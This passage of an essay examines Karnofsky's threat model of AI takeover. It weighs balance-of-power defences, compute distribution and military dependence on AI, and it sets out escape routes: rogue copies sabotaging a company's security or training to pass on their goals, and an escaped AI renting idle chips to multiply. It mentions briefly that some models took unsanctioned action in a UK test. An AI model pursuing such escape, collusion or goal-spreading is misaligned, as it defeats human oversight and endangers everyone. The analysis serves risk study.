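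The critic's last point makes takeover look more likely in one respect. States in such a race would protect their AI research from spies and missiles in fortified sites, with separate power supplies and a small, isolated staff. The AIs would then have a headquarters without tricking anybody, because the same defenses may also keep out inspectors who could discover that something had gone wrong. Karnofsky's AIs have to acquire land and weapons, which a frightened government might give them.

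It is less clear that a race would help the AIs coordinate. An American and a Chinese system would have different training and few permitted ways to talk, and their human owners would be watching for any contact between them. However, a government at war would be reluctant to switch off the AI that ran its defences.

### Other AIs, states and armies

A natural reply to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have their own AIs, and would use them, along with their police and armies, against any group of AIs that rebelled. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI. But he thinks it fails if AIs as a whole have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because the defenders' AIs would then side with the rebels. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

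That answer is correct given his premise, but the objection disputes that premise. A balance of power fails if all the major AIs rebel together, but it may work well if only one developer's model rebels. The similar training methods that Karnofsky cites are some reason to expect the same fault in several models. In the UK test, though, most of the models took no unsanctioned action.

The distribution of hardware supports the objection for now. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If every copy of these companies' models had turned against humanity that year, most of the world's AI chips would still have been used for something else. However, much of the remaining compute would have been no help in defending people. Epoch AI thinks the remainder probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that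 recommend products or generate images. It also expects OpenAI and Anthropic in particular to use a growing share of the world's AI compute.

Computing capacity is also unevenly distributed between countries. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. A country with few chips could not run enough AI copies of its own to match millions of hostile ones, though it would still have soldiers and could cut its internet cables.

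Armies are a bigger obstacle to an AI takeover when humans operate them. Karnofsky's AIs cannot seize a barracks over the internet, and any weapons they designed would have to be made in a factory. A takeover becomes easier if armed forces come to depend on AI for drones, supplies and communications. Karnofsky expects this dependence to develop because AI will be useful, though he doesn't think a takeover strictly requires it. For AIs of human ability, it seems close to necessary, since they have no better way to overcome people with guns.

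### If only some copies are harmful

If 1% of the copies share the harmful goal, a population of 160,000 contains 1,600 rebels, no more than many criminal organisations have. A population of 317 million contains about 3 million, more than the US armed forces. But in both cases the other copies outnumber the harmful ones 99 to 1, and Karnofsky's comparison of numbers now favours humanity.

Karnofsky accepts this. He told Wiblin and Harris that if safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones, the result could be a world rather like the present one, where there are plenty of evil people but the law-abiding majority keeps them in check. He said this could be "a fine ending". He also expected the safe AIs to help by testing other systems and finding the dangerous ones.

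A harmless majority provides a defence only if its members act. Law-abiding people outnumber criminals, but they also report them, pay for police and testify in court. A harmless AI that thinks reporting crimes is not its job adds nothing to the defence. The 99% would have to include many AIs assigned to watch the others, preferably built on different models so that they did not share the same faults.

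Where the harmful copies work could matter more than how large a share of the population they are. A thousand of them spread at random through the world's offices could commit a lot of fraud, but they could be far more dangerous if they all worked on one AI company's security or on training its next model, because they might be able to pass their goal on to later models. A person who deliberately gave copies a harmful goal would try to place them in such jobs.

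A small group could also grow. Karnofsky considers a cautious world that runs human-level AI on only a tiny part of its hardware, and he fears that this could be more dangerous in some ways. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could make money, rent idle chips through human partners and multiply, with few other AIs to compete with it. It would have the same trouble as METR's rogue agents in earning an income and finding chips to rent. The danger would be greatest after a sudden halt to AI development, which would leave millions of chips idle and their owners eager to rent them out.
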